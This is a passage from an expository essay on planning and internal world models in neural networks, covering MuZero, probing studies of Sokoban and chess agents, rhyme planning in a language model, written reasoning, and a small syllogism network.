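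In Gomoku, the search sometimes placed a stone on an occupied point or continued after a player had won. In one example, White completed a row of five after Black had won, but the predicted value still favoured Black. So the network kept track of who had won without fully representing the rule that a win ends the game. Guei and colleagues argue that MuZero copes with such errors partly because the search averages many values, so that overestimates and underestimates cancel. But in two of the Atari games, performance fell when the search grew to thousands of continuations.

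These pictures may overstate how closely MuZero's hidden states usually resemble the game, because Guei and colleagues trained the networks so that the pictures could be made. For the Atari games, they also trained the encoded and predicted hidden states to agree. Playing strength changed little overall. Standard MuZero isn't trained this way, and Guei and colleagues cite earlier work in which its encoded and predicted states often diverged.

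*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested the standard training in three simpler tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and Breakout. The learned model predicted rewards accurately over one or two steps, but its errors grew with each further step and were larger for series of actions that the agent was unlikely to choose. When the researchers removed the learned preferences that normally guide the search, planning with the model worked to some extent for the pole and failed completely in the other two tasks. With the preferences restored, planning did better than the preferences alone for the pole and the spacecraft, but the improvement was much smaller than with a perfect simulator.

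An organism gains most from Craik's kind of model when considering an action it wouldn't normally take, but MuZero's model was least reliable for such actions. The model's main benefit, He and colleagues suggest, may be to help the program represent values and moves better. The results in Go are more favourable, so how much MuZero gains from trying out moves seems to depend on the game. MuZero also shows that offline use and shared structure don't have to occur together. It runs a model forward, but that model may share little of the game's structure, whereas Othello-GPT represents the board well and there is little evidence that it runs the game forward.

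### Plans in networks that nobody built to plan

Researchers have also looked for planning in networks with no separate model and no search procedure. The theorem on general agents does not establish whether such networks plan using the information they contain about their actions.

Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. The agent's network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. The researchers trained linear probes to read, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. Together these readings formed a route for the player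 and for each box.

The routes became more accurate with further rounds of computation, even while the player stood still, and the agent solved more puzzles when it had extra time before its first move. The researchers then added vectors from the probes to the agent's activations to represent a different route, and the agent usually followed it. This meets the test of intervention, and the routes concern pushes that haven't happened yet. But the agent could build a route without ever calculating a complete future position. Bush and colleagues interpret the evidence this way, with the agent extending paths from the boxes and the marked squares until they meet.

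The evidence from chess is similar. Jenner and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero in positions they chose for having one clearly best line of play. A simple probe identified the move the network would make after its opponent's reply with 92 per cent accuracy. The researchers also replaced the activations for single squares with those from a slightly different position. This had an unusually large effect on the choice of first move when the square was the one where the later move would end. The network therefore uses information about a future move to choose the present one. But because one line stood out in each position, the study is better evidence that the network looks ahead than that it weighs alternatives.

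Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model released in 2024. They gave the model a line of verse ending in "grab it", and it wrote a rhyming second line ending in "rabbit". Patterns of activation for "rabbit" and "habit" appeared at the end of the first line, before the model wrote any of the second. When the researchers suppressed the pattern for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added a pattern for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green". This kind of change worked in about 70 per cent of cases across 25 poems.

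The model had two possible endings available before it began the line, so it was doing more than choosing one word at a time. But the experiment doesn't show that it tried out a line for each ending to see which was better. A person can pick a rhyme and write towards it without drafting both versions. The researchers also found these patterns using a simplified copy of the network, and they say the method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

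### Reasoning on paper

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. A model given the tram problem might write that waiting one second leaves 6 metres and waiting another leaves 2. This text describes states that were not in the input, so it seems to be offline use, though it is harder to say where the internal model is.

Craik noted that writing helps with forgetting. A person who calculates the tram's position with a pencil keeps each result on the page and works out the next in their head. The page alone can't predict anything, just as a file of weights can't. Similarly, a language model's text holds the intermediate states, and the network produces each new state from the earlier ones. The network and its text can therefore use a model offline together, even if the network's activations never hold the whole sequence at once.

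This requires the later steps to depend on the earlier ones. If somebody changes "6 metres" to "7 metres", the next distance should become 3. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic inserted mistakes into language models' written reasoning and also cut it short. The effect on the final answer varied greatly between tasks. If the answer stays the same whatever the text contains, the text at most describes a calculation that happened elsewhere, and it may only be a plausible-looking explanation. Those models are old now, but the same test applies to newer ones.

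Some systems plan entirely in words. WebDreamer, which Gu and colleagues published in 2025, has a language model propose actions on a web page, describe how each would change the page, and judge whether the result brings the task closer to completion. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) rebuilt WebDreamer with an open model, Qwen3-VL-32B. The system considered three actions and ran three written simulations of each. It judged every simulation ten times, giving 1 for success, 0.5 for progress on the right track and 0 otherwise, and took the action with the highest average score.

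As the full title reports, agents gained little from such a model when they also had tutorials. One possible reason is that the agents already knew from the tutorials what their actions would do. Another is that the same language model proposed the actions, predicted their effects and judged the results, so a mistaken belief about a button could affect all three stages. In either case, an agent can go through every step of Craik's loop and gain little if the simulations add nothing it didn't already have.

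### A small network that deliberates

According to Johnson-Laird, people try out possibilities as well as actions, by looking for a counterexample to their first conclusion. Anthony had this contrast between a first impression and further thought in mind when he built his syllogism network.

The network receives the form of a syllogism's two premises and predicts how often people choose each of nine answers, one of which is that nothing follows. One of its two pathways, "intuition", passes the premises through only four internal numbers. The other, "deliberation", combines five small groups of numbers and adjusts how much each group counts for each syllogism. Anthony repeatedly trained the network on about four fifths of the 64 syllogisms and tested it on the rest.

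| Network | Adjustable numbers | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 2,505 | 0.71 |
| Intuition pathway | 165 | 0.73 |
| Deliberation pathway | 470 | 0.82 |

The deliberation pathway did significantly better than the intuition pathway. Its largest gain was in predicting how often people say that nothing follows, where the correlation rose from 0.44 to 0.71. This looks promising because a reasoner usually needs a second model to reach that answer. But Anthony had made the intuition pathway weak on purpose, and the deliberation pathway's advantage over the ordinary network was not statistically significant.

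The five groups inside the deliberation pathway took on different roles. In one trained network, removing the most heavily used group reduced the correlation from 0.85 to 0.26, while removing another made no difference. But none of the groups has been shown to represent a possible arrangement of people.

The design also makes revision impossible in Johnson-Laird's sense. The two pathways process the premises separately, and the deliberation pathway never receives the intuition pathway's conclusion, so it can't test or withdraw that conclusion. It produces its answer in a single pass. The network learned to match people's answers, including their mistakes, so a high correlation doesn't mean that it reasons well. Anthony accepts that the network has not been shown to build models or search for counterexamples, and proposes checking whether the deliberation pathway helps most with syllogisms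 that require more than one model. A positive result wouldn't show whether the network had represented a second possibility or had only learned which premises tend to make people say that nothing follows.
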